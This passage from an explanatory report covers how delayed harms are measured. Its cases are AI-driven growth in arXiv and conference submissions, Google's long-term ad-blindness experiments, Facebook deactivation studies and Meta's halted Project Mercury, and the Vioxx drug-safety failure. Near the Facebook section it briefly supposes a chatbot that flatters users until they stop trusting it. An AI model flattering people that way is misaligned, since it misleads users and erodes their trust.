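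They also report that the closest pairs of papers that do not cite each other are 77% closer together than the closest pairs that do, which suggests duplicated work. But their sample contained ten times as many pairs that do not cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger sample will usually be closer by chance alone.

### More papers for the same reviewers

AI can also harm science by using up the time of people who check papers. arXiv is a server where scientists in many fields post papers before journals review them, and volunteer moderators screen what arrives. Submissions doubled between 2016 and 2024, then doubled again in two years. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, called it a "stopgap" and said that September's submissions had led to almost 9,000 support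 tickets.

Conferences in computer science have grown even faster. Most of the table's figures for the theory conferences STOC, SODA and ITCS and the machine-learning conference ICLR come from STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The latest STOC figure comes from STOC's list of submissions.

| Where scientists submitted papers | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
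| arXiv, September 2024 and September 2026 | 20,569 | 40,363 | 96% |
| STOC, 2026 and 2027 | About 800 | 1,665 | About 108% |
| SODA, 2026 and 2027 | Not given | Not given | 50% |
| ITCS, 2026 and 2027 | Not given | Not given | 66% |
| ICLR, 2026 and 2027 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200% |

STOC's committee has 99 members. If every paper had three reviewers from the committee, each member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions. Code review similarly slowed at the firms whose programmers adopted coding agents, as the amount of code grew.

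STOC responded by limiting authors to five papers each, submitted under their own names, and by publishing every submission. Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The committee permits authors and reviewers to use AI, but it is concerned that people can now produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it, and then cannot answer questions at the conference.

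The two institutions' rules can also conflict. STOC requires authors to post each paper on arXiv before the conference deadline, which was 2 November. Someone who began posting on 1 October could post only four papers by then and would need a co-author to post the fifth.

These figures show more work for reviewers, but more submissions could also mean more good science. The best evidence of harm to other people comes from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers, and that other people's good papers can wait "days or weeks" as a result. This delay is a modest externality. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).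 Researchers with sound papers on the subject had to submit them elsewhere.

Nobody has yet shown that overworked reviewers are accepting more bad papers or rejecting more good ones. STOC's committee says it "might happen" that authors cannot explain their results. The committee could measure how often this happens by counting the authors whose video talks showed they did not understand their papers, and reporting the number.

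The limits also have drawbacks. Avasthi (2026) accepts that arXiv's moderators are under great pressure, but objects that how fast science enters the record now depends on their free time rather than on how much science people do. A scientist who uses AI tools to get from question to result in days has to wait, and papers that arXiv rejects still count towards her limit. Papers that authors hold back are hard to count, so arXiv could overestimate the value of the rule. The cap did not stop submissions from growing. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although the total might have been higher without the cap.

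### Solved problems and unasked questions

A narrower range of topics need not mean less knowledge, since a field may learn more from many attempts at one central problem than from scattered work on minor ones. In 2026 AI solved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for decades, and STOC's committee lists the ease of solving important problems among the reasons for its new rules. Hao and colleagues excluded mathematics and computer science, so they could not have observed most of these successes.

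Their data offer little support for the view that a variety of topics makes a field better. Across 252 subfields, topic range was almost uncorrelated with citations or with a measure of how far papers took research in new directions. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that variety does a field no harm and probably gives scientists more options, but the result is equally consistent with variety making little difference.

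However, solving a famous open problem does not show that scientists are still finding new questions, because somebody had already thought of that one. Hao and colleagues fear that scientists may stop finding new questions. AI papers scored lower than others on the measure of new directions, which fits that concern, but this again compares one kind of paper with another. Both views could be right, since science could be answering known questions faster while opening fewer new ones. For some years, the answers would be much easier to see than the drop in new questions.

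To test this, researchers could count the new topics that appear in each subfield every year and still attract papers five years later, then compare early adopters of AI with later ones, as Chen and Stratton did with firms. They should report the range covered by a fixed number of papers and by all papers together. If AI makes each paper less distinctive but increases the number of papers enough, the first measure will fall while the second rises, and few people would call that a loss. If lasting new topics become rarer after a subfield adopts AI, the harm is real even if citations keep growing.

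For writing, researchers should randomise whole groups, such as schools, because writers copy from one another as well as from the chatbot. Some schools could get an assistant that gives everyone similar ideas and others an assistant designed to vary them, so no school would have to give up AI. Readers could then judge whole collections of stories instead of single ones. Researchers have also begun to study how to assess the loss of diversity in advance, as in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026). A developer could add such an assessment to its pre-launch tests, since it requires texts rather than years of follow-up.

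Conferences could check the quality of reviewing by sending a random sample of papers to two separate panels every year. If the panels agree less often as submissions grow, reviewers are probably making more mistakes.

Researchers who study collective output can compare it with the stories and papers that people wrote before they had AI, and arXiv's records go back to 1991. This gives them a baseline that nobody had to plan for, whereas researchers who study lost skills are running out of people who don't use AI. But the older work can't show what scientists would have written in later years without AI.

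## Google and Facebook: two companies that measured delayed effects

AI chatbots are too new for anyone to know what ten years of use will do to people, but search engines and social networks have existed for more than twenty years. Google and Facebook have both measured delayed effects of their products on users. Google learned that showing too many ads would eventually cost it money, and it roughly halved the number of ads in phone searches. According to documents that emerged in a lawsuit, Meta, which owns Facebook, ended a study in 2020 after people in a pilot who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling better.

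### How people learn to ignore ads

Google earns money when people click ads, so a short A/B test may well show that a page with more ads earns more. But people who keep seeing irrelevant ads gradually pay less attention to all ads, including useful ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this "ads blindness". It also reports the opposite effect, "ads sightedness", in which good ads made people more willing to click.

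Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the immediate effect of the extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. Even a small variation can hide the slow effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models, so they changed the experiment.

In the first design, one randomly chosen group sees more ads than usual for about three months, while another sees the usual number. Both groups then see the usual number. If the first group still clicks less often, the earlier ads must be the cause, because both groups now see the same kind of page.

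With this design, researchers have to wait months for any result. Google therefore added a third group, which sees the extra ads for only one day. Google picks a new group each day, at random, from people who normally see the usual page. On any given day, the one-day and long-term groups see the same number of ads, but only the long-term group has had time to get used to them. The difference between their click rates is the learned effect, and researchers can follow it as it grows.

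Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's readiness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level, roughly following an exponential curve.

### More revenue today, less over a year

Suppose Google adds more ads and its revenue immediately rises by 6%. People then gradually become 10% less likely to click an ad, along an exponential curve with a time constant of three months. (These numbers are invented.) After t months, revenue as a multiple of its old level is:

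1.06 × [1 − 0.10 × (1 − e^(−t/3))]

The 1.06 is the immediate gain, and the part in square brackets is the learned loss.

| Time since the change | Immediate effect | Learned fall in clicks | Revenue compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +6% | 0% | +6.0% |
| 1 month | +6% | −2.8% | +3.0% |
| 3 months | +6% | −6.3% | −0.7% |
| 12 months | +6% | −9.8% | −4.4% |

A two-week test would show a gain of about 5%. The company would be ahead in total until about the sixth month, but over the whole year it would earn 2% less than if it had changed nothing.

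The one-day group matters most around the third month. By then, a manager who compared the long-term group with people on the old page would see a 0.7% fall and might conclude that the change made no difference. She would see from the one-day group that an immediate 6% gain was offsetting a learned loss of about the same size, which was still growing.

### How Google changed its decisions

Google could not run a three-month experiment for every change, so its researchers built a model that predicts the learned effect from measurements taken in a short test. According to the related conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the best predictor was ad quality, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google then included the predicted long-term effect in the score it used to judge experiments. In the invented example, a manager would see a predicted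 long-run loss of 4.6% next to the immediate gain and would reject the change.

In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear so that it accounted for each ad's long-term effect on users. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, although they do not give revenue figures.

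Each long study supplied only one data point for the model, and the researchers found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. Google also identified people by cookies, small files that disappear when someone clears their browser. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* by following members' accounts to study how people respond to ads over time.

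A more basic limit is that Google's score counts users' annoyance only if it changes what they do. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads that people would have seen, and found that time on Facebook rose by only 6%. A company that looks only at usage can't tell whether ads hardly bother these people or whether they dislike the ads but put up with them.

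### How often a short test gives the wrong answer

Google's experience with ads may not be typical. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that helps a platform's results in the short run seldom harms them in the long run. Netflix researchers examined 200 A/B tests and found that the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The experts also suspected that published work exaggerates how often results reverse, because reversals make better stories.

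This is evidence against a strong general tilt towards short-term gains, at least when the long-term harm is to the company. But large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If Netflix's rate held at a platform of that size, running tests for six more weeks would change about 500 decisions a year. Platforms also tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so researchers know little about how those effects develop.

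The reversals that Sigerson and colleagues describe often involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time on Facebook fell | After a year, time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from a group's feed, including one against clickbait | After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, the group was less active |
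| YouTube gave "trashy" videos a lower ranking | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

Facebook needed a long holdout to learn what happened after two years. In a holdout, a company keeps some users on a different version while everyone else gets the standard one. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, describes how Facebook also kept some people free of ads for years. At least seven platforms have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more.

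But in nearly all these comparisons, the long-term outcome was activity, revenue or whether people came back. Even a two-week test that predicted next year's activity perfectly might not show whether users had become lonelier.

### Predicting next year from two weeks

Companies that cannot wait for a slow outcome can try to predict it. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed doing this with a "surrogate index", which combines several quick measurements. Researchers first use past data to work out how these measurements predict the eventual outcome. They then run a short trial, predict each participant's outcome from the same measurements, and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

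For example, a music service might find from past data that the chance of still subscribing a year later is two percentage points higher for each extra day of use in the first two weeks and ten points lower for each complaint. If a new version adds one day of use and 0.05 complaints per person, the predicted effect is a gain of 1.5 percentage points (1 × 2 − 0.05 × 10).

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method:

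- Nothing except the new version makes the two groups differ systematically, which random assignment ensures.
- The new version affects the final outcome only through the quick measurements.
- The measurements predict the outcome equally well in the trial and in the past data.

When these conditions hold, the index can be very useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a commercial experiment in which predictions made after the first month were indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months.

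The index can also fail badly. People with a lot of free time may listen more and keep their subscriptions longer. If the service sends everyone constant reminders, they may listen on more days but become irritated and cancel. The index would then predict a gain when the true effect was a loss. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month experiment on ads at the music service Pandora, predictions based on ordinary user data were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign. They add that the index can make a prediction look more precise than it is, because the usual margin of error does not include the chance that the assumptions are false.

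The method is little use for a new kind of harm. Nobody has data that link people's first weeks with a chatbot to their reasoning ability ten years later, so researchers can't work out which early signs predict harm until they have at least a few long studies.

### Six weeks without Facebook

Outside researchers have measured how users feel, which Google's score and Facebook's activity figures leave out. The largest trial took place before the 2020 US presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for one week.

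Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the one-week group, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result is not significant after the researchers adjust for the many other outcomes they tested.

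These effects are small. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions. By Lehr's rule, a trial needs about 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If everyone in the Facebook trial had complied, the payments for staying away would have totaled about $1.2 million, far more than any one user would spend to measure the effect.

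The effect of using Facebook for years could be larger or smaller. The trial measured only five extra weeks of absence, in a tense election season, among people who were willing to leave for $25 a week and whose friends stayed on the service. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of spending less time on screens.

### Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges

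A natural experiment can show what happens when a whole community starts using a product. Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before it opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates Facebook arrived at 775 US colleges with a national survey of students' health.

They used the same method as Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents, comparing changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. If the average score for poor mental health rises from 10 to 13 at a college that gets Facebook, and from 8 to 9 at one that doesn't, the estimated effect is 3 − 1, or 2 points. The colleges can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their scores would have risen equally without Facebook.

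Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate this to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect appeared to grow the longer students had access.

Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that mental health at the colleges would have followed the same path without Facebook. Facebook reached elite universities first and many community colleges last. Before it arrived, the first group already had worse mental health than the last, and the gap was about as large as Facebook's estimated effect. If either group is left out, the result is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because its students had the longest exposure and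 may have been more vulnerable. That may be so, but more vulnerable students might also have got worse faster without Facebook.

Facebook had no news feed in those years, so the result may not apply to the current version. The paper did not appear until 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard, when billions of people already used social media. The two studies together make a small average harm likely, though neither is strong enough to establish its size with confidence.

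### Project Mercury

Meta could have had such evidence much sooner. In late 2019 it designed its own deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury. School districts suing Meta and other companies describe the study in a November 2025 court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with others who kept using them as usual. The research firm Nielsen would help, and the researchers would combine surveys with records from the apps and people's phones.

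In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. According to the plaintiffs, Meta then halted the project and blamed the result on "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked colleagues whether that could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that had hidden its research on cigarettes.

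Meta disputes this interpretation. According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the pilot was meant to test whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that the study ended because they could not. People who give up Facebook may say they feel better because they expected to. This is a serious problem, as it was in Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI.

But that was a better reason to redesign the study than to abandon it. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having the comparison group leave for a week too, so that everyone took part in a deactivation study. They still found an improvement, although people who stayed away longer might also have expected a larger benefit. The plaintiffs chose which Meta documents to quote, and their account of Mercury doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge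 how much Meta learned from the pilot.

Meta continued some research of this kind. Its staff worked on Allcott and colleagues' election study, in which account deactivations began in September 2020, the same month as a Mercury presentation that the plaintiffs cite. Outside academics had the final say over the election study's analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta alone decided what happened to Mercury, and the public learned of its results five years later through a lawsuit.

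### The verdicts and settlement of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

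Much larger sums followed in August. A New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). On 26 August, Meta settled claims from 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial at which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify.

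These outcomes don't measure Facebook's effect on the average user. The Los Angeles jury decided one woman's case, and a company may settle because a trial is risky. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues is better evidence of the average effect, but it included only adults, whereas the lawsuits concerned children and teenagers.

The settlement gave Meta a financial reason to care about such harm, but only years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $17 billion in 2026 was worth about $9.6 billion in 2020. If Meta's managers had put the chance of paying it at one in ten, its expected cost would have been roughly $1 billion when they were deciding what to do about Mercury.

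### Whose money was at stake

Google's researchers found a delayed cost that they could measure in revenue, the same unit as the benefit. A manager could subtract the revenue lost to ads blindness from the revenue gained by showing more ads, and use the result to earn more. Mercury's researchers measured mood, which Meta's accounts don't record. If a larger study had confirmed that people felt better without Facebook, the obvious response would have been to help them use it less, which would have reduced Meta's advertising revenue.

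Google and Facebook differ in many other ways, so a comparison within Facebook is more convincing. When Facebook wanted to know whether clickbait would eventually make people less active, it followed a randomly chosen group for two years, so it had the users, skill and patience for long studies when its own business was at risk.

Mood is also harder to study than clicks, which may explain part of the difference. A company has to ask people how they feel, and people in a deactivation study know what they have given up, which could affect their answers. Facebook could have avoided that problem by adding questions about mood to its long holdouts. Volunteers could have agreed to be tested without knowing which version they had, and answered the same questions after a month, a year and two years. The clickbait holdout would then have shown whether a better feed made people happier as well as more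 active.

An AI company could do the same with two versions of a chatbot. Without such questions, the company will probably notice a slow harm only if it makes people cancel. If a chatbot flatters people until they stop trusting it, the company will lose subscribers and have a reason to find out why. But a student who talks to the chatbot every evening instead of calling her sister will probably renew, so the company probably won't notice that harm.

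## Vioxx and the surveillance of medicines

Meta could end Project Mercury without telling anyone, but companies that sell medicines must report the side effects they learn of, and regulators also look for harms themselves. The best-known failure of that system involved rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. It caused heart attacks, and about 20 million Americans had taken it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

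Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen relieve pain by blocking one enzyme, but they also block a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach, which can cause ulcers. Rofecoxib (Vioxx) acts mainly on the first enzyme. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a faster review because it seemed likely to cause fewer stomach bleeds. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks, as the FDA official Kweder (2004) told the Senate.

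### Fewer ulcers and more heart attacks

After approval, Merck ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to confirm the benefit to the stomach. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes how researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to a high dose of rofecoxib or to naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The table gives events per 1,000 people treated for a year, using later, corrected figures for heart attacks.

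| Event | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events | 21 | 45 |
| The most serious of these | 6 | 14 |
| Heart attacks | 7.4 | 1.5 |

For every 1,000 people treated for a year, those on rofecoxib had 24 fewer stomach events (eight of them serious) and about six more heart attacks than those on naproxen. Decision-makers rarely see a benefit and a harm measured in the same people over nearly the same period. But the published article described the difference in heart attacks as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with rofecoxib.

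The article also left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, reporting 17 against four with naproxen. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that published the article, revealed in *Expression of Concern* that at least two authors had known of the three cases months before publication. Merck replied that they had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance, the Canadian journal CMAJ reported. The editors later pointed out that this date was a month earlier than the one for stomach events, so Merck had counted the benefit for longer than the harm. The FDA had the full figures from August 2000, and even the published figures were already alarming.

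### Whether naproxen explained the difference

Merck argued that rofecoxib was safe and that naproxen had protected people's hearts, as aspirin does. The VIGOR trial could not settle this because nobody in it took a placebo. Kweder explained that patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have had no pain relief on a placebo and would have left the trial.

If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%, far more than aspirin prevents. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen prevented about 14%. HealthDay describes a study of Medicare patients that found a larger effect, 25% fewer cardiovascular events. Even with a 25% reduction, the naproxen group would have had only about five heart attacks without the drug, and the rofecoxib group would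 still have had nearly four times as many.

Jüni and colleagues also pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib. By the end of 2000, these showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with other treatments (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), and the researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug years earlier. Their evidence was weaker on the disputed point of whether rofecoxib itself raised the risk. A breakdown in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* gives a relative risk of 2.93 against naproxen but 1.04 against placebo, with an interval for the placebo comparison (0.34 to 3.12) compatible with either a tripled risk or no increase. This evidence justified an urgent placebo-controlled trial of heart attacks, but it less clearly justified withdrawal.

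The FDA chose to wait for placebo-controlled trials that Merck was already running for other reasons. Kweder defended this choice, arguing that observational studies had produced conflicting results and could not easily separate the drug's effect from those of smoking or diabetes. In April 2002 the agency added information about heart attacks to the label and advised against long-term use of the high dose. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist who testified at the same hearing as Kweder, said the new label had not changed how often doctors prescribed that dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

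### The trial that ended sales

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report randomly assigning 2,586 people to a standard dose or a placebo. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 15 and 7.8 per 1,000 people a year, so the risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times as high. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

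It now looks doubtful that the extra risk from Vioxx was a delayed harm. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the risk became apparent only after 18 months, but Patient Care Online reports that Merck later admitted using the wrong statistical test to support that claim. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron, Sandler and colleagues, 2008), found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time and that the data were compatible with an early increase.

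The harm may therefore have begun soon after people started taking the drug, and have gone unproven for five years because too few people were in the right kind of trial. A larger trial can reveal a small harm that starts early, whereas a harm that starts late requires a longer one. By Lehr's rule, detecting a rise from 7.8 to 15 events per 1,000 people takes about 3,500 people per group, followed for a year. If Merck had started such a trial when the VIGOR results came out in 2000, it could have had an answer by about 2002.

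### Why doctors did not notice

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients who take rofecoxib for a year. At the rates in APPROVe, she would expect 0.8 heart attacks, strokes and similar events without the drug and 1.5 with it. About 18% of such doctors would see two or more events in a year even if the drug were harmless, and 44% would at the higher rate. A doctor who saw two would have no reason to suspect the drug, especially if her patients were elderly. About half of the events among patients taking rofecoxib would have happened anyway, and she couldn't tell from an individual heart attack whether the drug had caused it.

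Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took in the late 1950s, harmed an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children, probably far fewer people than rofecoxib harmed. But many of the children were born with severely shortened limbs, a condition otherwise so rare that a few cases in one clinic were enough to raise suspicion.

Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated the harm from rofecoxib in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. Among people who had used painkillers of this kind, they identified 8,143 who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and compared each with up to four similar people who had neither. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, its main competitor. For high doses the figure was 3.58, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence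 interval 1.27 to 10.11) because only ten of the people with heart disease had been taking a high dose.

Researchers can turn such a ratio into a national total by multiplying the years of use by the usual rate of heart disease and by the proportional increase in risk. If people took a drug for a combined ten million years, and it doubled a usual rate of eight heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, it caused 80,000 extra heart attacks. Graham told the Senate that the Kaiser results implied nearly 28,000 extra American cases, while the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe implied 88,000 to 139,000. Nobody counted these cases individually, and the estimates depend heavily on the assumed risk.

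Estimating the drug's harm from trends in hospital stays is simpler but can be badly misleading. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale. Americans had roughly 750,000 such stays a year, so a national rise of that size would mean about 140,000 extra a year, as many as Graham's highest estimate for the drug's whole time on the market. Doctors also adopted a more sensitive definition of a heart attack in 2000, which probably accounts for part of the rise.

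### What a reporting ratio measures

The oldest method of surveillance is to collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and companies tell a regulator about suspected side effects. The FDA moved its collection of these reports to a new system in March 2026. The regulator doesn't know how many people had a side effect without reporting it, so analysts check whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. In this invented example, they compare one drug with all the others in the database.

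| Reports about | Heart attack | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,000 | 796,000 | 800,000 |

Heart attacks make up 2% of the drug's reports (200 / 10,000) and 0.5% of the others (4,000 / 800,000), so the reporting ratio is 4. The table does not show how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes heart attacks four times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether 100,000 people took the drug or ten million.

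The ratio also changes when people's reasons for reporting change. If a newspaper story prompts 400 more people to report old heart attacks, the drug's share rises to 5.8% (600 / 10,400) and the ratio to 11.5, although no additional heart attacks have occurred. If 30,000 patients report a rash instead, the share falls to 0.5% and the ratio to 1, which would hide a real danger.

Adverse event reports exaggerated the risk of rofecoxib (Vioxx), and publicity increased the number of reports. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* gives a reporting ratio of 17.85 for heart attacks, while the trials suggested that the drug multiplied the risk by between two and five. After the VIGOR article, doctors sent about as many reports as before, but lawyers sent many more.

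In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues checked when the World Health Organization's database would have raised an alarm about Vioxx and heart attacks. The ratio crossed their threshold in the last quarter of 2004, too late to protect patients because the drug had already been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database, 93% happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards. The ratio peaked in 2008, nearly four years after sales ended. However, the researchers searched for narrow terms such as "acute myocardial infarction", and might have seen a warning sooner if they had included reports that said only "myocardial infarction".

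Doctors report fewer than 10% of serious drug reactions, by one estimate. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice* that doctors care most about the patient in front of them, and a report does little for that patient. He considers this a bigger reason for underreporting than lack of time. He would rather have doctors record reactions properly in the patient's health record. Spontaneous reports are still useful for rare and distinctive illnesses, where even a few cases are suspicious.

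### Searching health records

In 2007, partly in response to rofecoxib, Congress required the FDA to build a system that looks for harms without waiting for reports. The resulting Sentinel System held data on 178 million health plan members by 2016, according to Patadia and colleagues. Insurers and health systems keep the records themselves but store them in a common format.

To ask a question, FDA scientists first define which patients count as new users of a drug, which other drug to compare it with, which diagnoses to look for and how long to follow people. Sentinel's coordinating centre turns these choices into a program and sends it to the organisations that hold the data. Each runs the program on its own records and returns summary results rather than patients' files. The centre then combines the results and adjusts for differences such as age and earlier illness. Unlike a collection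 of reports, these records include people who took the drug and stayed well, so they provide a denominator for calculating rates of harm.

The FDA received many reports of bleeding with dabigatran, a blood thinner it had approved in 2010, and used an early version of Sentinel to investigate. The records showed no more bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. A later, larger FDA study of Medicare patients found fewer strokes and brain bleeds with dabigatran but more bleeding from the stomach and bowel, so the first result had been somewhat too reassuring.

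Such a system could probably have detected rofecoxib's heart risk early. In European health records covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found that by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as otherwise. But their method did not correct for confounding, and the ratio later settled at about 2, so the early figure was probably too high. They also knew which drug and illness to look for, and data in such systems can arrive six months to a year late.

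The 2007 law also gave the FDA more power over companies. After approving a drug, the agency can require its maker to study a known serious risk, or a sign of one, if it judges that spontaneous reports and Sentinel will not be sufficient. It can demand a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough. It can also order a safety change to a drug's label, restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug, and seek fines. Before the law, the FDA usually had to negotiate with companies, and nearly a year and a half passed between the publication of VIGOR and the new rofecoxib label.

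### Comparing people with themselves

Patients who take a drug often differ from those who don't in unrecorded ways. Self-controlled designs avoid much of this problem by comparing periods when a person was taking the drug with periods when the same person was not. Genes, sex and long-standing habits are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference in outcomes.

Suppose 100 children each had a vaccine and one seizure during the same year, and researchers suspect that the vaccine causes seizures within 14 days. If 12 of the seizures happened in the 14 days after vaccination and 88 in the other 351 days, the rates are 0.86 and 0.25 seizures a day. The children were therefore about 3.4 times as likely to have a seizure on a day soon after the vaccine as on any other day.

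Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used a related method, the case-crossover design, in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. They found about 3,200 British rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. For each person, they compared the three months before the event with up to four earlier three-month periods, leaving a three-month gap between periods. People had been taking rofecoxib in 41.9% of the periods just before the event and 29.1% of the earlier ones. After adjusting for age, the odds of taking rofecoxib were 1.83 times as high in the period just before the event.

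They also compared the patients with other rofecoxib users in the usual way and found an increase of only 18%. The self-controlled method would have revealed the harm two years after the drug's British launch, a year sooner than the usual method. The two-year estimate was very imprecise, though, with an interval from 1.88 to 8.25.

The case-crossover design can overestimate a drug's risk when the drug is becoming more popular, because people are more likely to be taking it in the later period than the earlier one even if it has no effect. This may have inflated the 83% increase. Researchers can correct for the bias by measuring the same trend in people who stayed well. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a Danish study that made this correction and could have found the link after a year and a half.

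Self-controlled designs work best for sudden events and for drugs that people start and stop. They are much less suitable for studying a decline over ten years of daily use, because the harm has no clear onset and there is no recent unexposed period to compare with.

### Late studies and false alarms

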